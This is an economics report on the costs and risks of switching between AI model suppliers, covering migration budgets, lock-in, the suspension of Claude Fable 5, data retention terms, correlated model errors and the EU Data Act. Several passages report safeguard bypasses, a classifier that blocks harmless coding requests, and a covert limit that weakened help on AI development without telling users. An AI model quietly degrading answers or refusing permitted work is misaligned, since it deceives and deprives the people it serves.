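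Rebuilding a cache costs little. A cache holds one model's intermediate calculations, which another model cannot use, but the new model can store its own after the first request. In the earlier customer-service example, processing the repeated text without a cache costs about 12 cents more. That is trivial as a one-time charge, but not if the software keeps changing models and incurs it at every step of a long conversation.

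### Approval and contracts

Verint considered only models that had passed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the best estimated accuracy, but it cost more and was unavailable in three of the four non-US regions compared. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Nova 2 Lite for requests that included files, so it needed two models to replace one.

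Casey and colleagues do not say how many hours the checks took. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) adds administrative controls and staff training to the business costs, also without figures. Delay could matter more than the lawyers' fees, since a firm that spent three months on a review would gain nothing from a price advantage that lasted three months.

Contract terms are usually confidential, so this example uses invented numbers. If a firm had promised its supplier $50,000 a month for another six months, moving to a rival that charges $40,000 a month would raise its total bill to $90,000 a month until the commitment ended. A commitment to a cloud company is less restrictive if that company also sells the rival model. For instance, a firm on Amazon's cloud could move to Claude without leaving Amazon.

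### When the saving repays the move

The following budget for the firm's migration is constructed. It assumes that the firm has no fine-tuned model.

| Step | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting five prompts | $20,000 | 40 hours each at $100 an hour, using Not Diamond's upper figure |
| Testing | $15,000 | invented, though Verint's work shows what the step involves |
| Changing the software | $10,000 | invented, since studies count lines and not hours |
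| Security and legal approval | $10,000 | invented |
| Running both models during the changeover | $5,000 | invented |
| Total | $60,000 | |

The rival would save the firm $10,000 a month, so the $60,000 move would pay for itself in six months. If the firm expects the rival's advantage to last only three months, it would recover just $30,000 and should keep its current model. For a three-month advantage to justify the move, the rival would have to be 40% cheaper.

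Most of these costs depend on the product's complexity, not its traffic. The same migration would pay for itself in 18 days if the monthly bill were $500,000, but would take five years if the bill were $5,000. This could be another reason why small applications mostly use one model.

Rapid releases give firms more chances to improve but less time to recover the cost of each move. If a supplier is about to retire the firm's current model, the firm must pay for a migration anyway, so only the extra cost of choosing a different supplier should count against leaving. Yet Kim found that only 8% of the 2,236 changes that named a destination moved to a different supplier, while another 16% added a second supplier and kept the first. Staying may reduce approval and prompt work, or developers may prefer the supplier they know.

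### What a routing layer changes

A routing layer, such as OpenRouter's common interface, translates a product's requests into the form each model accepts. LiteLLM is a free alternative that firms can run themselves. Many suppliers also accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a basic connection is easy even without a router.

Kim found that developers added a median of 164 lines when they introduced a routing layer during a migration. Applications that already had one needed 20 lines, and applications without one needed only 8. Kim concludes that a routing layer makes the fix smaller, but this comparison gives no evidence that it saves work. It doesn't prove that routing layers are useless either, because the applications without one were probably simpler.

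In the example budget, a router would mainly reduce the software cost. If it cut that cost from $10,000 to $2,000, the migration would pay for itself in 5.2 months instead of six, which is still too long if the new model's advantage lasts three months. OpenRouter's 5.5% fee would add $2,750 a month to a $50,000 bill, or $33,000 a year. The firm would have to switch models more than four times a year for the savings on migration alone to cover that fee. It could avoid the fee by running its own router, but would then have to do the engineering work itself.

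A router is more valuable when a firm moves only part of its work. Suppose routine questions account for $20,000 of the monthly bill, and a model at a quarter of the price can answer them. Moving those questions would save $15,000 a month. If adapting, testing and approving the cheaper model cost $20,000, the firm would recover that in under seven weeks, even after OpenRouter's fee. It could therefore profit from an advantage that lasted only three months, without moving its harder work.

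### Bargains first, higher prices later

Switching costs also affect what suppliers charge. Suppliers offer discounts to win customers because they can charge those customers more once leaving has become expensive. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) briefly surveys the theory, and *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) covers it at much greater length.

Suppose two identical suppliers can each serve the firm for $40,000 a month, and the firm will need a model for two years. In the second year, the firm's supplier can charge up to $45,000 a month, because the extra $60,000 over the year is no more than the cost of leaving. Both suppliers know this in advance, so they compete for the contract by cutting the first year's price to $35,000 a month. Over the two years, the firm pays $960,000, the same as it would have paid at $40,000 a month throughout.

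The firm loses if suppliers compete less fiercely at the start, or if a more efficient rival appears later and cannot win the firm's business. Migration takes real work, so staying is not always wasteful. The waste is clearer when a supplier deliberately makes its product hard to leave. Farrell and Klemperer argue that suppliers probably choose incompatibility too often, and they favour policies that promote compatibility.

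Switching costs can preserve monoculture as well as variety. In the platform game, these costs could keep rivals on different models, but if every platform had already chosen the same model, the costs could also keep them all on it after a useful alternative appeared.

Model prices have not yet begun the later rise that the theory predicts. According to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, OpenAI and Anthropic cut API prices roughly in half, and Anthropic estimated in its filing that the effect on its revenue growth was about $600 million. Kharazian, an economist at the corporate card and expense management company Ramp, also finds in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026) that cheaper models are pushing down business spending on AI.

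Low prices could result from ordinary competition or from suppliers hoping to charge more later. A supplier charging established customers more than new ones for the same model would be better evidence of lock-in. Public price lists can't show this, because large customers negotiate their discounts privately.

In *The AI boom is following a familiar script*, the consultancy Fideres expects lock-in to grow as workflows, connectors and trained staff accumulate around a model. It also acknowledges that AI could weaken lock-in by converting a firm's tools from one system to another. Some of this may already be happening, since 43% of the code changes in Kim's sample credited an AI coding assistant as a co-author.

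### What card payments show about consumers

Most consumers who subscribe to an AI service stop paying for it within a year. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) tracks subscriptions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in American credit and debit card records, and finds that between 20% and 45% of a supplier's subscribers were still paying it a year later. The records cover 174 million consumers from January 2021 to April 2026, and the main analysis uses the 82 million whose cards showed enough activity. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of the four services, nearly all of them on plans that cost $30 a month or less.

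Low retention doesn't by itself prove that people switch easily between suppliers, because some subscribers who cancel may move to a free version or an employer's account rather than to a rival. The increase in switching around major model releases is better evidence. Egan and colleagues also estimated a demand model in which consumers were very sensitive to price and cared much more about having an AI service than about which company supplied it.

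*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) estimates that inattention or the effort of cancelling roughly doubles sellers' revenue from subscriptions. This makes the low retention of AI customers more surprising.

Someone with a $20 subscription can try a rival model the same evening, without the test suite, security review or software changes that a business with a deployed product would need. Egan and colleagues excluded enterprise accounts, so their estimates don't measure how readily businesses switch.

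Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, contrasts the consumer figures with median annual revenue retention of 91% for business software, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. One reason is that revenue retention can be high even when most customers leave. For example, if a software company has one customer that pays $910 and nine that pay $10 each, and all nine small customers leave, it keeps 91% of its revenue but only 10% of its customers.

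### Agents with memory and permissions

An agent may store months of information about past cases and have permission to read email, change records or issue refunds. A deployer can copy the stored text to another model, but the new model may act on it differently. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compared agents that had the same stored information but ran on GLM, Gemma or DeepSeek models. Reloading the information into the same model made little difference. But in a test of how well the agents complied under pressure, GLM and Gemma differed by 3.3 percentage points, and Gemma and DeepSeek by 2.5. GLM and DeepSeek did not differ significantly.

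A gap of 3.3 points would change the outcome of 3,300 tasks per 100,000, which could matter a lot if the tasks were refunds. Even if the memory transferred perfectly, the deployer would have to repeat its safety tests. It might also need new approval for each system the agent can reach, though how much work that would add is a guess.

A deployer that keeps the product's memory and permissions in its own software can replace the model and leave the rest in place. If the supplier holds them, the deployer must also extract the data and rebuild the connections. OpenAI's Assistants API, for example, stored conversations on OpenAI's servers. When OpenAI closed it in August 2026, developers had to rewrite their software, not just change the name of the model.

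## When a shared supplier fails, changes its terms or errs

A deployer can usually choose when to switch models, but sometimes a model disappears without warning, and every firm that relies on it has to cope at the same time.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models, while its other models kept working.

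*The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) wrongly reports that the government ordered a suspension for every customer. The article appeared in a trade magazine for HR managers and uses the episode to warn companies against depending on one provider. The warning comes from an executive at Cohere, which competes with Anthropic.

An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable became available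 again the next day, after about 19 days.

Users of GitLab, a platform for software developers, got error messages when they selected Fable in its chat assistant. They could select another model by hand, according to GitLab's incident record, *2026-06-13* (2026). Engineers then removed Fable from the service.

Legion, an American company that makes tools for litigators and has Canadian developers, sued the US government on 23 June over losing access to the AI model Fable. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The case ended after Legion regained access, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

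Most companies probably lost little. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that Fable was so new that few had built it into their products. Choosing another model from a menu would help a firm much less if it had spent a year adapting its prompts and software to the one that disappeared.

Firms could not get around the suspension by buying Fable from a different seller. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all lost access to it, and Vercel told its customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when the model would return.

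Anthropic had also added a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests, and acknowledged that it would block harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) advised Vercel's customers to set up a second model to handle blocked requests.

### Whether it could happen again

The legal basis for the order was uncertain. The Commerce Department had used a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt may not count as an export, because the user never receives the model. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the department's export-control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Legion's case ended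 without a ruling on whether the government can issue such an order again.

A second American supplier may face the same risk. Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute calls this uncertainty "a big advantage to open models". Forrester warns that a European or Chinese supplier would expose a firm to a different government's controls. That risk is smaller with an open-weight model that a firm runs on its own computers, because no supplier can switch it off.

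### Outages that last hours

On 23 July 2026, a network maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted ChatGPT, the API and the Codex coding tool. OpenAI (2026) reports that some users had problems from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time. Service began to recover at 11:16, but the provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks then disrupted it again. During the outage, BTW Media reported problems in 12 parts of the API, two of ChatGPT and four of Codex, and said that OpenAI had not disclosed how many customers were affected.

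Anthropic had a shorter outage on 28 April, which lasted 78 minutes and affected six products, including the API and Claude for Government (Anthropic, *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API*, 2026).

The Fable suspension lasted 19 days, more than 60 times as long as OpenAI's outage. A customer-service company might handle a morning's outage by asking people to try again later, but it would need another model during a suspension that long.

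### New terms and hidden limits

When Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic began keeping the model's prompts and answers for at least 30 days, whichever company sold the access. For Fable's traffic, this rule overrode zero data retention agreements, under which the supplier doesn't store a customer's conversations, and there was no way to opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Customers with these agreements could keep their old terms only by staying on older Claude models.

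Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a prompt hoping one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic's staff can read stored conversations only through a controlled process, for instance when an automated system flags possible harm.

Banks, healthcare providers and law firms had trouble adopting the models on these terms, and Microsoft restricted its own internal use (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). OpenAI saw an opportunity. On 19 August it previewed a new safety monitoring system and reiterated that it offered businesses zero data retention (Forlini, 2026, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*). Within two weeks Anthropic announced a system that would hold monitoring data in the customer's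 own cloud storage.

Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which now includes Fable 5.2, still sets 30-day retention as the default, although Willing's headline implies that Anthropic dropped the requirement altogether. Eligible customers can have zero retention temporarily for internal applications, but Anthropic may withdraw it. A deployer that sells a product built on Claude needs separate terms before it can offer zero retention to its own customers. Competition from OpenAI probably helped customers win these concessions, though Anthropic attributes them to discussions with more than 100 businesses.

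Customers also objected to a hidden restriction in Fable 5. Anthropic had designed the model to give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models, without telling the user. It disclosed the restriction in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, the day after the model's release, the company responded to protests from researchers by apologising and promising to make the restriction visible.

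Few deployers do that kind of work, but how the restriction works matters to all of them. Software can send a request to a second model when the first visibly refuses, but it can't easily do so when the first returns a plausible answer that is worse than it could have been.

### Why firms buy too little protection

Suppose ten firms each have a 1% chance of failing on any day, either independently or because they depend on one supplier whose failure stops them all. Suppose also that the harm to society equals the square of the number of firms that fail. Harm grows faster than the number of failures because customers of one failed firm can turn to another, but have no alternative when all ten fail.

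| | Independent failures | One common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's daily chance of failing | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of firms failing per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Days on which at least one firm fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Expected social cost per day | 0.109 | 1.0 |

With a common supplier, the expected cost is 1% of 10², or 1.0. With independent failures, it is the variance of the number of failures plus the square of the average:

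10 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.1² = 0.109

The shared supplier therefore makes the expected cost about nine times as high, even though no firm fails more often or would see any difference in its own record.

If one firm moves to a separate, equally reliable supplier, the expected social cost falls from 1.0 to about 0.82. The firm still fails on 1% of days, though, so its own reliability gives it no reason to pay for the move. It has some incentive to differ, because it might win customers on a day when its nine rivals fail. But it could rarely serve nine other firms' customers at short notice, and it would lose customers to them when it failed alone.

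A firm could instead keep its main supplier and pay for a backup. Suppose one unit of cost is $100,000 and a failure costs the firm one unit. If the backup fails independently on 1% of days, the firm's risk falls from 1% to 0.01%, which saves it an average of $990 a day. The expected social cost falls by about $18,800 a day, because the firm can still serve its customers when the main supplier fails, and its rivals' customers can switch to it. At a price of $5,000 a day, the firm would turn the backup down, although the total benefit to society is almost four times the price.

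These results depend on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures. If ten failures at once did ten times the harm of one, the expected harm would be 0.1 whether or not the firms shared a supplier. That could be true of ten apps that write birthday messages, but it is less likely for ten firms that process urgent medical requests.

### What a second supplier covers

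The right backup depends on what goes wrong.

| Problem | Same model from another seller | Another model from the same company | Model from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of the developer's own service | probably helps | usually no help | helps |
| Government order against one model | no help | helps | helps, unless the order covers it too |
| New data terms for one model | no help if they apply everywhere | helps if its terms are unchanged | helps if its terms are better |
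| Wrong answers | little help | some help | more help, but less than one might expect |

Two suppliers may depend on the same infrastructure, so their outages can coincide. Suppose each supplier fails on 1% of days, and a fifth of those failures come from a shared cause, such as an outage at a cloud company that both use. A firm that uses both suppliers would then have no service on about 0.2% of days. Having the second supplier would prevent about 80% of the outages the firm would have with only one, compared with 99% if the suppliers failed independently.

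The backup must also have enough spare capacity. If all ten firms choose the same backup, it has to take on ten firms' work within minutes of the main supplier's failure. A firm that has never tested its prompts on the backup may get unusable answers.

### Two models with the same mistakes

A second model is less useful against errors because different models often make the same mistakes, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy. They also found that models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for differences in ability. A deployer that uses one model to grade another may therefore overlook errors that the two models share.

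A standard formula expresses how much independent information a group of models provides. If a deployer averages the forecasts of n equally accurate models, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, then

effective number of independent models = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing variances. If each forecast's error has variance σ², the average of n forecasts has error variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent forecasts has error variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

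| Models averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| No limit | no limit | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.25 |

When the correlation between models' errors (r) is 0.6, three models count as about 1.4 independent ones, and even an unlimited number count as less than two. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82 between forecasting errors, which can serve as an approximate r. At those values, three models count as about 1.1 to 1.2. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured 60% agreement between wrong answers, but that figure is a poorer match for r because it covers only cases in which both models were wrong.

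Many deployers need a right answer and not an average. Suppose two models are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, and r is 0.6. The chance that both are wrong on the same question is

0.1² + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064

The second model is therefore wrong on 64 of the 100 questions that the first gets wrong, compared with 10 if their errors were independent. If the deployer sends every disagreement to a human, it also catches cases in which both models are wrong but give different answers. If the models give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, about 38 of the first model's 100 errors would still go unnoticed. If their errors were independent and each model picked at random among three wrong options, about three would go unnoticed.

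A deployer can test a possible backup model on cases that its main model got wrong. This is more informative than comparing overall accuracy, since two models that are each 90% accurate could share nearly all of their mistakes or almost none.

### Why rival developers make similar models

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies when competition between developers gives deployers more variety. In the paper's game, developers divide their investment among several skills, such as coding and mathematics. A developer's payoff is the rate at which its model wins comparisons with rivals, weighted by the importance of each skill, minus the cost of investment.

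When developers turn investment into skill in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which their models have the same profile of strengths. If that equilibrium is stable, small differences between developers produce only small differences between their models. This plausibly describes companies that hire from the same pool of researchers and train on much of the same public text.

Larger differences can lead developers to specialise. In one of the paper's examples, two skills, say coding and writing, have equal weight. One developer improves four times as much from investing in coding as from investing the same amount in writing, and its rival has the opposite advantage. Each unit of investment costs 1/18, on a scale where winning every comparison is worth 1. In equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its stronger skill and nothing in the other. For the coding specialist, slightly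 more investment in coding would raise its win rate by 1/18 per unit, which only just covers the cost. The same investment in writing would raise it by half as much, which would not cover the cost.

If both developers were as good at each skill as the specialists are at their best one, then by the same calculation each would invest 1.25 units in coding and 1.25 in writing, and their models would be identical.

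The weights can also lead quite different developers to the same result. In another example, one skill has 65% of the weight, and two developers have different ways to improve it. Both put all their investment into that skill, and their models end up with almost exactly the same balance of strengths.

### Similar scores, different strengths

Raman and colleagues then examined records from LM Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The data covered 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, with a focus on eight categories. From July 2024, the top model's lead over the tenth fell by 53%, and its lead over the fiftieth by 66%. Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. For every ten points further behind a developer was in a category, its next release typically gained 4.8 more points there, after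 adjusting for the developer's usual progress in that category and general progress at the time.

Yet the models did not all acquire the same strengths. The researchers removed each developer's overall lead and each category's average score, then compared what remained. The developers' remaining scores were about as similar as random reshuffling would produce. Of 104 combinations of a developer and a category, 29 stayed above or below expectation in every quarter. Cohere, for example, kept an advantage in creative writing. These differences grew at first but later shrank.

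Google's and Meta's models still resembled each other. Both were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and weaker in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models belonged to a different cluster. A deployer that uses Claude may therefore get more variety from Gemini than from GPT, although the differences are small compared with what all these models share.

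The study is compatible with the evidence on shared mistakes, because it measures strengths in broad categories rather than errors on individual questions. One model could be better than another at coding even if the weaker model also gets wrong every question the stronger one does. Preference votes can also fail to reflect errors that voters overlook. The study does not establish that leaderboards caused the convergence, because competition and technology developed together.

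In Raman and colleagues' model, leaderboard designers can change what developers build by changing the leaderboard's weights. If they gave extra credit for correct answers to questions that most other models get wrong, a developer would have more reason to correct mistakes that its rivals share. The existing incentive is weaker because a developer whose model fails on the same questions as its rivals' models does not fall behind them on those questions, although deployers would value a model that got them right.

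## Rules that make changing supplier easier: the EU Data Act

A deployer can bargain with its supplier by threatening to leave, but the threat is weak if leaving is slow or expensive. The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) gives customers of cloud and similar services rights that make leaving easier. Since 12 September 2025, any provider that serves customers in the EU, including American companies, has had to honor these rights.

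### How a customer leaves

Each provider must set out the customer's switching rights in a written contract. Suppose a customer gives notice on 1 February 2027. The notice period can last at most two months, so the transfer must start by 1 April. The provider then has 30 days, until 1 May, to complete the switch. Meanwhile, it must keep the service running and give reasonable help. After the switch, the customer has at least 30 days, until 31 May, to retrieve any remaining data before the provider must erase it.

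If a provider cannot meet the 30-day limit for technical reasons, it must explain why within 14 working days of the request. It can then take up to seven months, so the transfer in the example could last until 1 November. The customer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it considers suitable.

The European Union defines exportable data as the inputs and outputs, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service generates. Customers can also take applications and other digital assets that they have a separate right to use. They cannot take anything that the provider or a third party protects as intellectual property or a trade secret.

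Providers' technical duties depend on what they sell. A company that rents out basic infrastructure, such as servers and networks, must take reasonable steps to help the customer achieve "functional equivalence", meaning that the new service gives a materially comparable result from the same input. Sellers of software and development platforms have a lighter duty. They must offer open interfaces free of charge and adopt EU interoperability standards within 12 months of their publication for that type of service, according to *Data processing services and provider switching* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator that has enforced the Act in Germany since May 2026. Where no standard exists, they must export the data in a common machine-readable format.

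Until 12 January 2027, a provider can charge a customer for switching, but no more than the switch costs the provider. From that date, it cannot charge for switching at all. The ban does not cover ordinary service fees or penalties for ending a contract early. A provider can also still pass on the cost of moving data between services to customers who use two side by side (multihoming).

Trial versions are exempt from all the switching rules. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from the ban on charges and from the duties on functional equivalence and standards, but their providers must still follow the limits on notice and let customers export data.

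### Contracts with months left to run

Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* points out that EU lawmakers have not clarified whether the Act lets a customer end a fixed-term contract early or only have its data moved.

The difference could be large for the firm in the earlier example, which had promised its supplier $50,000 a month for another six months. If the Act lets the firm leave after two months' notice and a 30-day transition, it pays about $150,000 plus any penalty. If the Act covers only the data, the firm owes the full $300,000.

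The Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law, would amend the Data Act to expressly allow proportionate early termination penalties. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes two exemptions that the package would also create for contracts signed by 12 September 2025. One covers services that a provider has largely adapted to a customer's needs, and the other covers services from small and medium-sized providers. The ban on switching charges would still apply to services under either exemption, and neither exemption would cover basic infrastructure.

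Two European Parliament committees want to delete the exemptions because they fear long-lasting lock-in and expect some providers to relabel standard products as custom-made. The objection is a serious one for business software on long contracts. It matters less for access to foundation models, because a deployer that signed after the cut-off date would keep its full rights, and the leading model developers are too large to qualify as small providers.

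Member state governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament should agree its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and the two must then negotiate. The ban on switching charges will therefore start before any of these amendments can become law.

### Whether access to a model counts

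The Act's switching rules apply to "data processing services" and do not mention foundation models. A data processing service gives customers on-demand network access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources, which can include software and applications as well as servers.

Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues on the University of Oxford's law blog that a foundation model sold to businesses through a metered API is legally similar to a cloud service. The comparison seems to fit, since a deployer sends requests whenever it likes, shares the supplier's computers with other customers and pays for what it uses.

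An API is more like business software, which the Act covers, because a deployer sends in its own data and instructions for processing. A supplier could still argue that its API is not covered. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Data processing service* excludes services in which the customer uses only a function that data processing makes possible, such as music streaming, and the supplier's customers likewise receive answers without controlling the computers that produce them. The comparison is weak, though, because someone streaming music only receives songs and does not send in data to be processed.

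Gauci's reading is therefore probably right, but it remains a lawyer's opinion. Greenberg Traurig reports a continuing dispute over whether the definition applies to the underlying infrastructure or to the service the customer gets. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) answers common questions about the law, but the Commission does not treat those answers as authoritative.

The new service must also be the "same service type" as the old one, with the same primary objective and main functions. Replacing one general-purpose model with another should qualify, but replacing it with a specialised translation service might not. The Act covers moves to a customer's own computers too, so a deployer could rely on the Act when switching from Claude to a copy of Kimi that it runs itself.

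A firm that pays by the token and stores nothing with its supplier will rarely need these rights, because it can leave by sending its requests to another supplier. The Act matters more to firms that have signed long contracts or whose supplier holds their data.

### The costs that remain

The budget in the section on switching costs put a typical migration at $60,000. The table assumes that the Act covers model APIs.

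| Step | Cost in the example | What the Act changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting prompts | $20,000 | the deployer can take its prompts, but they may work worse on the new model |
| Testing | $15,000 | past requests and answers can serve as test cases, but someone must still judge the new answers |
| Changing the software | $10,000 | open interfaces, and later standards, may reduce the work |
| Security and legal approval | $10,000 | providers must publish which country's law governs their infrastructure, which may save a little time |
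| Running both models | $5,000 | the old supplier must keep the service going but can charge its usual fees |

If open interfaces halved the software cost, the total would fall to $55,000, and a move that saved $10,000 a month would pay for itself in 5.5 months instead of 6.

Abolishing data transfer charges would save this firm almost nothing, because text takes up little space. At roughly four bytes per token, a million customer-service conversations of 21,000 tokens each come to about 84 gigabytes, which would cost about $8 to move at 9 cents a gigabyte. A company with a petabyte of video would pay $90,000 at the same rate, so the ban is far more valuable to ordinary cloud customers.

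The Act should help more when a supplier stores an agent's conversations, since these are plainly inputs and outputs. It is unlikely to help with a fine-tuned model, because the supplier would probably claim the adjusted parameters as its intellectual property and refuse to hand them over.

A deployer changing models most wants functional equivalence, meaning comparable answers to the same prompts. The Data Act requires suppliers to help customers achieve this only for basic infrastructure. A model supplier could not fulfil such a duty anyway, because it does not control how a rival's model responds.

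### Competition inquiries into cloud and AI

Regulators have also examined the cloud companies through which many deployers buy models. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on the largest digital platforms. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* describes them as the EU's two largest cloud providers and finds that their proprietary technical features make switching difficult. It adds that their large investments in AI services reinforce their position.

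Both companies have six months to comply. They will have to let customers move data more easily and switch between software services offered through their clouds, and violations can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud Markets*). A separate investigation is considering how well the Digital Markets Act suits cloud services in general. Simmons & Simmons expect its final report by May 2027.

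The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reached similar conclusions in its final decision on cloud services in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Its inquiry group recommended that the authority consider using its newer digital markets powers, which let it set rules for individual companies.

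In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud providers, limit other firms' access to computing power and skilled staff, and give the cloud providers sensitive information about their partners. The study did not find that anyone had broken the law.

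All three authorities were mainly concerned with concentration, but dependence on a cloud company can also affect which model a firm deploys, as the dominance of OpenAI's models on Azure suggests. A firm that can easily combine Azure with a model from elsewhere has more choice, although it may still pick the same model as its rivals.

### Easier switching can increase or reduce variety

Lower switching costs do not always save customers money. In the earlier example of two identical suppliers, a first-year discount offset the second-year increase of $5,000 a month. If a rule halved the $60,000 cost of leaving, the discount and the increase would both shrink to $2,500 a month, so the firm would still pay the same total over two years.

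A lower switching cost helps the firm when a better supplier appears. Suppose that at the start of the second year a rival can serve the firm for $36,000 a month instead of $40,000, saving it $48,000 over the year. That would not cover a $60,000 move, but it would cover a $30,000 move and leave $18,000. The lower switching cost also limits what the existing supplier can charge, even if the firm never leaves.

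How switching affects users can depend on where the market starts. For example, in the platform game with equal numbers of writers and programmers, suppose a new rule cuts the switching cost from 0.05 to 0.01, measured on the same scale as the platforms' payoffs.

| Starting point | Move that the rule makes profitable | Gain before switching cost | Users' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both platforms use Model 2, and Model 1 becomes available | one platform moves to Model 1 | 0.0375 | rises from 0.825 to 0.85 |
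| One platform uses Model 3 and the other uses Model 2 | the second platform moves to Model 3 | 0.02 | falls from 0.855 to 0.84 |

In the first market, high switching costs kept both platforms on the same model when users would have benefited from two. In the second, high switching costs kept the platforms on different models, which benefited users. A regulator that measured the rule's success by counting switches would judge it a success in both markets.

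Lower switching costs also make it easier for established customers, not just new ones, to copy other firms and adopt a popular model, so most of a market could move within weeks. They can also leave sooner if the model disappoints, provided that its mistakes are easier to see than they usually are in hiring.

### Standards, fair access and shared computing power

Some proposals go further than making it easier to change supplier. Vipra and Korinek recommend that regulators set standards for the most capable models, including for interoperability and non-discrimination.

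A common format for requests would save deployers little work, since many suppliers already accept OpenAI's. The Data Act goes further, requiring EU standards to address "behavioural interoperability" between services. If a standard could make every model respond to a prompt in the same way, switching would take almost no work, but deployers would have less reason to switch and the models might share more mistakes. Standards can also lag behind new features. The Act requires them to leave room for technical advances, but a deployer that used only standard features to keep switching easy would still give up the newest ones.

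Another proposal would make leading developers sell access to every deployer on fair terms. This would stop a developer that also sells its own applications from refusing to supply a competitor. However, a fair price is hard to set. In the earlier example, a developer that sold a quadrillion tokens could cover its training and running costs at $2 per million. But if only half of such training projects produced a model that anyone wanted, the developer would need $3 to pay for the failures. A regulator that set the price at $2 would discourage further training projects. A low regulated price would also attract more deployers to the leading model, which would increase monoculture.

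Equal access can conflict with safety too. A strict duty to treat all customers alike would have stopped Anthropic from limiting Mythos 5, which has weaker safeguards, to selected partners. A safety exception would permit such limits, but a developer could then use safety as an excuse to exclude a competitor. Someone independent would therefore have to check the developer's reasons.

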